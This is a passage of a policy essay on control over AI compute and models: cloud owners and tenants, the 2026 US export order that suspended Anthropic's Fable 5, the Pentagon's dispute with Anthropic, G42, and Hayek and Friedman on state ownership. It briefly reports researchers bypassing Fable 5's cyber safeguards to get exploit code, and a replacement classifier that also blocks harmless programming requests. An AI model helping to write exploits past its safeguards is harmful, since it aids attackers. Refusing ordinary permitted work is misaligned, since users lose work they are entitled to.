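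In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had a material influence over OpenAI's policy but did not control it, partly because OpenAI had come to rely less on Microsoft for compute. The authority therefore had no grounds to investigate the partnership as a merger. The legal test is whether one company can determine another's policy in general, so Microsoft could have lacked that general control and still been able to dictate where OpenAI bought its machines.

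### What owners have asked for

Owners have mostly wanted money from their tenants. SpaceX told investors that it was renting to Anthropic to "monetize unused compute capacity" (The Deep Dive, *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, 2026). By November 2026, more than half of its income came from renting compute to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, 2026). In August, Musk temporarily renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", and he reportedly told staff that revenue per chip mattered more than performance on tests.

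The other main demands from owners have been exclusivity and access to information. Exclusivity gives an owner some control over whom the tenant deals with. For several years, Microsoft could stop OpenAI from renting other companies' machines, and OpenAI accepted this in return for money and compute it would have struggled to find elsewhere. Access to information is often commercially useful, and it also helps an owner check whether a tenant is keeping its promises.

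Demands about what a tenant's AI does or whom it serves are much rarer in the public record. Musk set his condition in a post on X and has not been seen to enforce it. The company OpenAI obtained stronger limits on how SpaceX could use OpenAI's models in Cursor, but as a supplier of models.

The events at OpenAI in November 2023 are the closest a host has come to deciding how a developer governed itself. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft, the company's host. Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's promised $10 billion and that much of the money was to come as cloud compute, so Microsoft could have put great pressure on the company by withholding the rest. There is no public evidence that it threatened to. It did offer jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees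 signed a letter saying they might go. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft had the people, the compute and the data to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Microsoft received a non-voting board seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

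## Governments that command private owners

A government can order a company to turn a customer away even if the company owns every chip in the data centre. The government doesn't need to own any of the machines, and it loses no rent when the customer is refused. In that case, the owner lacks the discretion it would need to control the customer.

### Watching a hub and closing it

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain where this power comes from. International networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A bank that wants to exchange payment messages will join the network that most other banks use, which makes the network more attractive to the next bank. A state with legal authority over a hub can see what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and keep others out (the "chokepoint effect").

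One of their two main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian bank-messaging cooperative. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get records of international payments from SWIFT, which kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks because European law required it to. Members of the US Congress had also been pressing for sanctions on SWIFT itself.

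Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs domestic institutions as well as authority over the hub. In finance, the United States had a Treasury office experienced in running sanctions. On the internet, their other example, American agencies could collect a great deal of data from American companies but had few legal means of shutting foreigners out.

American companies own most of the world's AI compute and make most of the leading closed models, so the United States clearly has authority over the hubs. Its threats are easier to believe than a company's, because evicting a tenant that pays $100 million a month would cost a cloud company the rent but cost the government only some tax. When the government first tried to cut off access to a model over a network, in June 2026, it was much less clear whether American law allowed this.

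### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it for cyber defence.

The government soon learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which makes Fable 5, replied that in its own test, weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The company also says government researchers agreed that its safeguards were very strong.

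The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Bloomberg's report of the letter, carried in News Times (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. He didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. They covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

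The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, though its other models kept running. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to catch misuse. It could therefore study what users asked for, but it couldn't reliably tell Americans from foreigners.

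Amazon owned many of the machines that Anthropic used, held shares in the company and resold its models. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models' safeguards with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at the Commerce Department, would neither confirm nor deny this at a congressional hearing in July, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. If the report is right, Amazon set off Anthropic's worst disruption of the year without using its control of the machines or its contracts. Nothing suggests that Amazon wanted a worldwide shutdown, which also cost it sales.

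On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered about 100 organisations, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

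He withdrew the controls completely on 30 June, and both models began to return the next day, after nineteen days. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious ways round those safeguards, staff for joint research, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing. The government thus gained the use of compute that it didn't own and that Anthropic mostly rented from others.

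Anthropic had been testing models with the government for almost two years, and it publicly supports giving the state a legal power to block unsafe releases, so it might have made some of these promises anyway. The clearest change in its conduct concerns Fable 5. Anthropic considered the behaviour Amazon had found to be routine defensive work, but still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes Fable 5 slightly worse for customers.

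Anthropic also had reasons to keep the government happy afterwards. Fortune (2026) points to its federal contracts, its planned stock-market listing and the risk that the government could switch its models off again. Other developers had seen that this could happen to them too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how, on the day of the partial release, another company launched a new model to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't share their models voluntarily before release.

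### An order to the developer

The letter bound Anthropic, which made the models, and did not mention the companies that owned the machines. No data centre had to stop operating, and chips that had been running Fable 5 could run Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The cloud companies that resold Fable 5 also lost access, because Anthropic controlled it.

The June case is therefore poor evidence that owning compute gives control, because the government relied on Anthropic's control of the model's weights. If Anthropic had published them, an order to Anthropic would have achieved very little, and the government would have had to give orders to the companies whose machines could run the model. Orders to the five biggest owners would have covered most of the world's AI compute, but not a foreign company's own servers.

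Owning its compute wouldn't have protected Anthropic either. Google runs its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centres, and Lutnick could have sent Google the same letter. An American developer that buys machines to avoid a cloud provider's control still has to answer to the government.

The order may not have been lawful. Lutnick relied on export rules, including a provision about foreign military intelligence that names particular countries, though his letter covered all foreigners. Mayer Brown points out that the export bureau issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as something other than an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the government's likely argument that giving someone access to a model amounts to releasing the technology, because they can copy its abilities by distillation. The essay compares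 this with ordinary software, whose source code a skilled engineer can sometimes work out from the version that computers run. The rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

No court settled the question. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, claiming that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, according to Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. It dropped the case after access returned, according to a note from its lawyers, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A government can have wide discretion in practice even if a court might eventually rule against it, because a company facing criminal penalties will usually obey an order before challenging it.

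### The Department of War and Anthropic's two limits

The government had tried to change Anthropic's conduct earlier in 2026, with less success. Its military began using Claude in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic later said it had agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* takes this account from Anthropic's own court filing.

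The department could have bought another company's model. Instead, on 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that foreign enemies might use for sabotage. Hegseth also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

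That last measure could have harmed Anthropic more than the loss of its military contract. The contract was worth up to $200 million, less than five days' rent on the lease Anthropic signed with SpaceX in May. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If they had obeyed the ban as Hegseth announced it, they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic as customers, and Anthropic would have lost most of its machines. The government would have used compute owned by others to punish a developer. The companies read the ban more narrowly and kept offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon.

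Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. The cases went in opposite directions:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the measures |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Judges refuse to suspend the label under the other law |
| 27 August | District court, California | Lin rules for Anthropic on four of five claims and blocks the first label permanently |
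| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Judges uphold the second label by two votes to one |

Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that days before Hegseth called the company a supply risk, he had proposed forcing it to supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she thought this would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. She also found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models it had already installed in national security systems.

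The appeals court was applying a 2018 law that defines the risk partly as a danger that someone will "manipulate" a system to disrupt it or deny its use. Anthropic argued that the definition required bad intentions. The majority disagreed, holding that the label depends on what a supplier does, not why, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA, which represents technology companies, warns that the government could now use the law against any contractor whose licence terms it dislikes. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made much the same point in her dissent.

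The two courts disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after installation. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. A supplier can shape a model's behaviour before delivery, and a customer that wants improvements has to keep accepting new versions from the supplier.

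The label upheld in Washington remains in force. It lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but doesn't ban Anthropic from the whole federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

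### Who controlled whom

Anthropic tried to control the government by making access to Claude conditional on two limits. The department depended on Claude to some extent. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a *Washington Post* report that the military kept using Claude in the bombing of Iran after Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk. But Anthropic couldn't switch off a model it had already installed. It could refuse to supply future versions and keep its restrictions in the ones it did supply, but the department could then change suppliers.

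The government tried to control Anthropic by making government business conditional on dropping the limits. Anthropic gave up the business and kept the limits, though the dispute may well have made other contractors more cautious.

Anthropic's different responses in March and June fit the earlier account of leverage. In June, the government asked for small concessions, such as a stricter classifier and more cooperation on testing, while the worldwide loss of Anthropic's newest models threatened its main business. In the military dispute, the demand went against principles the company had publicly defended. Giving way might also have driven away staff and customers, and the courts soon blocked the most damaging part of the threat.

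OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order in February. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said that the contract preserved its limits on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Much of its case in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) was that it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safeguards and involve its own cleared staff. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon itself. After criticism, the two sides added wording that ruled out intentional surveillance of Americans.

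Because OpenAI runs the model, it can update a classifier or stop answering requests. Keeping the model in a data centre is the strongest safeguard against a drone that loses its radio link and has to choose targets alone, because that drone can't call the model. It is a weaker safeguard against a drone that stays connected, and it gives no protection against surveillance, since an agency would want to search through millions of recordings in a data centre anyway. OpenAI's limit on surveillance therefore depends on its contract and on its ability to notice a breach.

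It also depends on OpenAI's willingness to use the power it kept. The appeals court's majority treated Anthropic's ability to build restrictions into Claude as a reason to call the company a risk. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked something the department considered lawful and necessary, the department could make the same argument about OpenAI. Running the model in the cloud preserves OpenAI's limits only if the department doesn't object strongly enough to act against them.

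### What G42 gave up

Threats to withhold American technology have changed a foreign company's conduct at least once. G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Its close links to China included Huawei equipment and shares in Chinese technology companies. It wanted advanced Nvidia chips, and from 2023 American export rules required licences to send them to the Emirates.

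In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the group was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Its investment fund then sold its shares in Chinese companies. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined its board. The companies also signed a security agreement, which they had negotiated with help from the US and UAE governments.

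This is control in the full sense, because the United States influenced whom G42 bought from and invested in, and money alone wouldn't have been enough to get the chips. It worked partly because G42 knew what it had to remove, inspectors can see whose label is on a server, and the reward for complying was large. G42 may have preferred Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones anyway, so the order of events doesn't show exactly how much it gave up. The United States was offering to supply a company it had so far restricted, which is closer to a promise than to a threat to cut off an existing customer.

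The American terms later changed. In May 2025, the two governments announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large, and to bring their national security rules closer to American ones. Reuters reported a plan under which G42 would get a fifth of the chips and American companies the rest. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each if they met strict security and reporting requirements.

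These terms require more money and more information than the earlier ones. The reporting requirements let the United States watch how its customers use the chips, as it once watched payments through SWIFT. Because American companies will operate most of the Abu Dhabi campus, Washington can still give orders about those machines after they leave the United States. The Emirates has also gained some leverage. American developers want its cheap energy and money, so if Washington cut off the campus, it would hurt American companies and investors.

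### Chinese companies that rent abroad

The United States hasn't offered Chinese developers a comparable choice. It restricts sales of its best chips to them in order to slow their progress, and no change in a developer's conduct would reliably end the restriction. Cutting off access without demanding anything is denial rather than control, though it uses the same power.

Chinese companies responded by using chips in other countries. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives full of training data, to train models on rented servers with Nvidia chips. They planned to bring the trained weights home. In November 2025, the newspaper described an Indonesian data centre with about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, intended for a Shanghai company.

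American export law covered the chips much more clearly than renting them. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that providers might need a licence if they knew that a Chinese customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial training remained possible. The Remote Access Security Act would give the department explicit authority over remote access to controlled chips. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it was still pending in Congress at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown.

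Mayer Brown reads the bill as evidence that Congress thought the department lacked this power, although the June order to Anthropic depended on it. In November 2026, the Commerce Department nevertheless announced an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote access. Unless Congress has given it the authority, a cloud company could challenge the rule with the argument Legion made about Fable 5. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because a data centre in Indonesia may belong to a company with little reason to check its customers.

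### An email account in The Hague

A dispute over an email account worried European governments more than any chip rule did. In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions bar American companies from providing him services. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

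Microsoft denied that it had stopped or suspended its services to the court. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of Khan, the official under sanctions. Both versions could be true, since the court could have kept its services while Khan lost his account. It remains unclear who decided to disconnect him, and whether Microsoft would have cut off the whole court if the court hadn't solved the problem itself.

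The sanctions didn't make the court drop the warrant. In October 2025, the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed by a German state-owned company. The United States gained little from the cut-off, which gave the court a reason to leave Microsoft.

Governments can also use a provider to see a customer's data. In 2013, American investigators served a warrant on Microsoft for emails stored in Dublin, and Microsoft argued that the warrant didn't apply to data held in Ireland. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act. The law requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they possess or control when they receive a valid order, wherever the data is stored. Investigators need a warrant from a judge to read the contents of messages, and providers can challenge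 some orders that conflict with foreign law.

American officials can reach data stored in Paris if an American company holds it, though the law doesn't let them browse European data centres at will. Anton Carniaux, a director of Microsoft's French subsidiary, told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He added that this had never happened. Customers that hold their own encryption keys are much better protected, but they can't so easily encrypt requests to an AI model that the provider runs.

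In April 2025, Microsoft promised to contest in court any order to suspend its European cloud services. The promise gives customers more time and some assurance that Microsoft is on their side, but Microsoft would still have no right to ignore an order that the courts uphold.

### Alarm and conduct after June 2026

The June order applied to allied governments and companies too. Woodward and Rogoyski note that these allies lost access without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. They conclude that access to the best models is now a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from users in allied countries. They want dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own machines, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool resources with neighbours.

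They don't recommend that most countries try to train their own leading models, because the cost has been growing two to three and a half times a year. They also think the danger is mostly in the future. Attackers still usually get in through basic failings such as unpatched software, which a government can fix without Fable 5.

Lawyers gave companies more modest advice. National Law Review (2026) recommended that companies identify every product and internal tool that called the suspended models, including those that switched automatically to the newest version, and reroute them. Many could go back to Opus 4.8, which kept them in business but left them with a supplier subject to the same government.

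Little public evidence suggests that customers abandoned American models. Legion dropped its lawsuit when it got Fable 5 back. Anthropic later expanded its contracts with SpaceX, which it probably wouldn't have done if it expected to lose many foreign customers. These signs are indirect. Large organisations are slow to change suppliers, and some may have tested an alternative and kept it ready without outsiders knowing.

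Staying can be reasonable even for a badly frightened customer. Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year from a product that needs Fable 5, with no substitute. Nineteen days without it would cost the firm about $5.2 million. If the firm expects that to happen once every ten years, it should spend at most around half a million dollars a year to prevent it. A hospital network or an electricity company that relied on such a model for its defences would have reason to spend more, as would anyone who expected the next order to last a year.

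Public opinion is a poor guide to what customers will do, because answering a survey question takes far less effort than moving an organisation's systems. One survey about fears of an American "kill switch" comes from Proton, the company to which Khan moved his email. Proton sells an alternative to American services, so it benefits if people are worried.

European governments moved away from American technology most readily where it was easiest to replace. Even before the June order, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein had begun replacing Microsoft's office software on around 30,000 computers, and Denmark's digital ministry had announced a similar change. Free software is about as good as Microsoft's for writing letters. The best American AI models are harder to replace, because the alternatives are weaker and the strongest open-weight ones are Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski think relying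 on these Chinese models is politically riskier than people commonly assume. By November, according to UA.News, Cursor was considering phasing Chinese models out of its product.

Governments that built their own data centres reduced their exposure to an order like the one in June, because they could run an open-weight model there without anyone's permission. They still had to buy the chips, and Nvidia needs American permission to export its best ones to many countries, so a government that wants to replace its chips or add more may still need Washington's approval.

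## State ownership of compute

When a government owns data centres, its universities, companies and citizens come to depend on it for compute. People argued about this kind of dependence long before AI, in disputes over whether the state should own factories, shops and printing presses.

### Trotsky, Hayek and Friedman

Leon Trotsky, a leader of the Russian Revolution whom Joseph Stalin had exiled, wrote in a 1937 book that Stalin had expelled hundreds of thousands of people from the Communist Party and used the party newspaper to advise local officials not to employ those he hadn't arrested. Trotsky said that where the state is the only employer, this means starving slowly, and that the old rule that people must work to eat had become a rule that they must obey.

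Trotsky still wanted the state to own the factories. He thought the country would fall back by decades without a planned economy. The political remedies he proposed were genuine elections, freedom for parties, revived trade unions and open criticism of officials' plans.

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that state ownership of the means people need gives the state control over their ends. In a market, people may be unable to get materials because others want them too, without anyone disapproving of their plans. An authority that hands out all the materials has to judge whose purposes deserve them. It can then favour some purposes and block others without passing a law against any of them.

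His example is a boy whose weakness handicaps him in the job he wants. In a market, he may get a start by accepting lower pay. If an authority fixes the pay and picks candidates by a standard test, his willingness to make a sacrifice hardly helps him. A small team with an unusual idea for a model would be in the same position if a committee scored every application for compute against the same criteria.

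Hayek also thought that nationalisation creates a power nobody had before, rather than merely moving power from rich people to officials. In his view, a sole owner can decide a person's whole livelihood, and so can threaten to withhold everything they need at once, which no owner could do while property was divided. In *The Road to Serfdom*, he repeats the line about slow starvation and grants that private economic power can coerce people, but says it never controls a person's whole life.

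In *Capitalism and Freedom*, a 1961 essay expanded into a book in 1962, the economist Milton Friedman asked how a socialist country could let people campaign for capitalism, even if its leaders sincerely wanted to. The campaigners would have to earn a living, but the state would employ them all. They would have to raise money, but most rich people would be senior officials. They would have to buy paper from a government mill, print on a government press, send their leaflets through a government post office and rent a government hall. In a capitalist country, a radical has to persuade only one of many possible backers. Friedman pointed out that Karl Marx lived on money from the businessman Friedrich Engels.

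The book also says that the BBC, which had a monopoly on British radio, kept Winston Churchill off the air from 1933 until the war, while he was warning about Hitler. This is exaggerated. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), the BBC refused him a talk on India in 1931 and one on the economic crisis in 1932, in keeping with its practice of going along with reasonable government requests, but it let him join round-table programmes. He also gave a BBC talk in November 1934, in a series on the causes of war. Churchill's newspaper work supports Friedman's argument better, because when the *Evening Standard* dropped his column in 1938 over disagreements about foreign policy, the *Daily Telegraph* took him on.

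Friedman's other case is the Hollywood blacklist. Studios had refused since 1947 to hire about 150 people they suspected of communism. In 1957, the Academy Award for best story went to "Robert Rich", a pseudonym of the blacklisted writer Dalton Trumbo. By 1959, *Time* was reporting that blacklisted writers had worked on at least 15% of current films. The producer who had bought Trumbo's script said he owed it to his shareholders to buy the best one he could get. Friedman concluded that the blacklist failed because it cost the studios money, and doubted that the writers would have found work if the government had owned the studios.

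The blacklist is also evidence against his view. Under pressure from Congress, private owners agreed among themselves to shut people out, and did so for more than a decade. Trumbo got work by hiding who he was, so the market paid for his talent but did not protect his freedom to hold his opinions openly.

### One owner or many

Having many owners of compute protects users more when the owners decide independently. Suppose a group wants to train a model that criticises the government, and each owner of suitable machines has an 80% chance of refusing. With ten owners deciding independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With five owners it is 33%, and with one it is 80%. If all the owners fear the same minister, they will tend to refuse together, and having ten owners protects the group hardly better than having one.

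Having more owners makes it easier for a group to get compute only if the owners supply the same thing. If the group needs chips from one company, a building from another and electricity from a third, all three have to agree. If each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the project has only a 51% chance of going ahead. The AI supply chain has several products with a single supplier, such as extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes.

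Friedman also relies on sellers knowing little about their customers. A paper merchant, he says, neither knows nor cares whether a buyer will print the *Wall Street Journal* or a communist newspaper. A company that rents out chips by the hour is in a fairly similar position, but one that runs a model for its customers is not, because their words pass through its machines. Private ownership therefore protects dissenters less when they use hosted models than when they rent chips.

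A state that owned all the compute in its territory would satisfy the five premises much more easily than one cloud company among many:

| Premise | One cloud company among many | A state that owns all the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The user can move to a competitor | The user has to go abroad or do without |
| Exclusion | The company can close the account | The state can close the account and block foreign services |
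| Observation | The company has its own records | The state can add tax, police and telephone records |
| Credibility | The company loses the rent | The state barely notices the lost rent, though it may want the user's work |
| Discretion | Contracts, courts and regulators limit the company | The state writes the law that limits it |

The last row depends on who runs the courts. In the Soviet Union, an expelled party member had no independent judge to appeal to. In the United States, the Constitution restricts the government as an owner more than it restricts a private company. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the government couldn't require groups fighting AIDS to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive federal money. A private foundation could have imposed that condition.

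This protection works best when officials state their condition openly. In 1998, the court let a federal arts agency consider "general standards of decency" when choosing which artists to fund. Public compute programmes also choose among competing applicants, usually by merit. A researcher rejected because an official dislikes her subject would struggle to prove it, because she will receive the same letter as someone whose proposal was weak.

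Privately owned machines limit the control of even a very powerful state. Soviet dissidents copied banned books on private typewriters. Romania responded to the same problem in 1983 by requiring people to register their typewriters with the police and supply a sample of the type, so that officers could trace a leaflet to the typewriter that produced it. A developer that downloads an open-weight model onto its own server has a similar alternative to state-owned compute, though a server that can run the largest models is much harder to hide than a typewriter.

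### The case for public ownership

Supporters of public ownership answer that private owners already control people, who can't vote them out or appeal to a minister. For years, Microsoft decided where OpenAI could rent machines. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* reports a Federal Trade Commission finding that the largest cloud companies favored big firms they had invested in over smaller start-ups when allocating scarce chips.

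*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, describes several views of what would make AI public. Common Wealth, a British think tank, wants the public to own AI itself so that the public can decide how it develops. The Public AI network, a group of researchers and campaigners, calls for ultimate public control and permanent funding for the goods that public AI creates.

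Hayek would have said that an official is more dangerous than a millionaire, because the official has the coercive power of the state. He thought a member of a small racial or religious minority would be freer owning nothing, as long as other members owned enough to employ him, than owning a nominal share of communal property. Elections don't settle this objection, because the majority may want the state to refuse the minority's project. Voters also choose a government every few years on many issues at once, so few will change their vote because a laboratory lost its computing time.

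Hayek's defence of private property assumes that many people own it and act independently. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, so its ownership is much more concentrated than he and Friedman had in mind, though still far from a single owner.

A state can make users less dependent on any one supplier even if it owns only some of the compute. If private companies own the rest, a user in a dispute with either the state or a cloud company can turn to the other. The state is an alternative only if it has spare machines and gives commercial users access quickly.

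Regulation could also limit private owners' discretion. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator post compares cloud computing to electricity and water, and proposes treating it the same way. Neutrality rules would stop a cloud company from favouring some customers over others, and structural separation would keep it from competing with the customers it supplies. The companies would still own the machines and collect the rent. A government enforcing these rules would gain some power over the companies but wouldn't choose each user.

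### Control by the users

A cooperative would put the people who need the compute in charge of it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) argues for this from the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for studying how communities manage shared resources. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gets the whole benefit of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. Ostrom found that many pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems had lasted for centuries because their users made rules and enforced them.

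Ostrom drew eight principles from communities that succeeded in managing shared resources. Several would directly limit an owner's control over users of compute. Under these principles, the people affected by the rules can help change them, and those who check on compliance are members or answer to the members. Penalties start small and grow with the offence, and members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.

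If twenty universities each paid for 200 chips and pooled all 4,000, a university with an urgent project could use 1,000 of them for a month and fewer afterwards. If it exceeded its allocation, the others might move its jobs to the back of the queue for a week, then cut its share for a term, and expel it only if it kept offending. A commercial provider can also warn customers before it cuts them off, but its customers have no vote on the penalties.

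The universities could still control one another. A majority could vote to stop a member from using the machines for military research, and the member would have to obey, leave or persuade the others. Outsiders would have no vote. The chips would also need replacing every few years, and members who paid less than their share would leave the rest with ageing hardware. Ostrom's irrigators had to clear their ditches every year but did not have to replace the river, whereas the universities would have to keep buying new chips from Nvidia.

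Garrido-Merchán counts large public programmes in the United States and Europe as compute held in common. His own test is whether the users hold the power to decide, and by that test the programmes look more like state ownership, because public agencies allocate the machines and researchers apply for them. A better example of compute held in common is the BigScience workshop, whose members built and jointly governed an openly licensed language model, though the French state owned the supercomputer it let them use.

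### What states own

Davies and Vipra count a scheme as public compute if the government funds a particular group's access to machines. Such schemes include general-purpose supercomputers, machines built for AI, networks of smaller local sites and vouchers for private clouds. In voucher schemes, the state pays for compute that a company still owns.

**China** comes closest to large-scale state ownership of compute, but many bodies share it. In 2022, the government approved eight national computing hubs and ten data centre clusters, partly to move computing work from the crowded east to the west, where energy is cheaper. City governments, state-controlled telecom companies and private firms all built data centres, and the state's share depends heavily on whether one counts the telecom companies. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many local centres were using only 20–30% of their capacity,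 and that officials were planning a national network to sell the surplus.

Operators sell access to these machines, and some cities give companies vouchers towards the cost. A city with idle machines can't easily impose conditions on a start-up that another city would welcome. The central government could still order every city to refuse the same company. It also regulates what public chatbots may say, whether or not they run on state machines, so it doesn't need to own the machines to do that.

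Europe's main public owner is EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries set up in 2018. Its largest machine, JUPITER, opened in Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. EuroHPC allocates the EU's share of machine time, and the host country allocates the rest. Applicants usually submit a proposal for expert review, and the rules give priority to research and civilian uses. By October 2025, EuroHPC had chosen nineteen sites as "AI factories", which offer start-ups and smaller companies machine time, data and technical help. The EU also wants to build up to five much larger sites with private companies, each with around 100,000 chips.

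Britain's AI Research Resource combines Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, with a smaller one in Cambridge. An independent review in 2023 had asked for at least 3,000 chips. Government research bodies decide who gets time, mostly through competitions open to academics and, in some cases, small companies. A government plan of January 2025 proposed expanding the resource twentyfold by 2030 and appointing programme directors to steer compute towards chosen missions. By comparison, in 2025 Microsoft and the British company Nscale announced a single site with more than 23,000 newer chips.

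**India** subsidises access to privately owned chips. By late 2025, its IndiaAI Mission had signed up private companies to supply about 38,000 chips, and approved users could rent one for an average of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The mission also chose developers such as Sarvam AI to build models for Indian languages and gave them large chip allocations. The government therefore decides who gets the discount, but a company it turns down can still rent from the same suppliers at full price.

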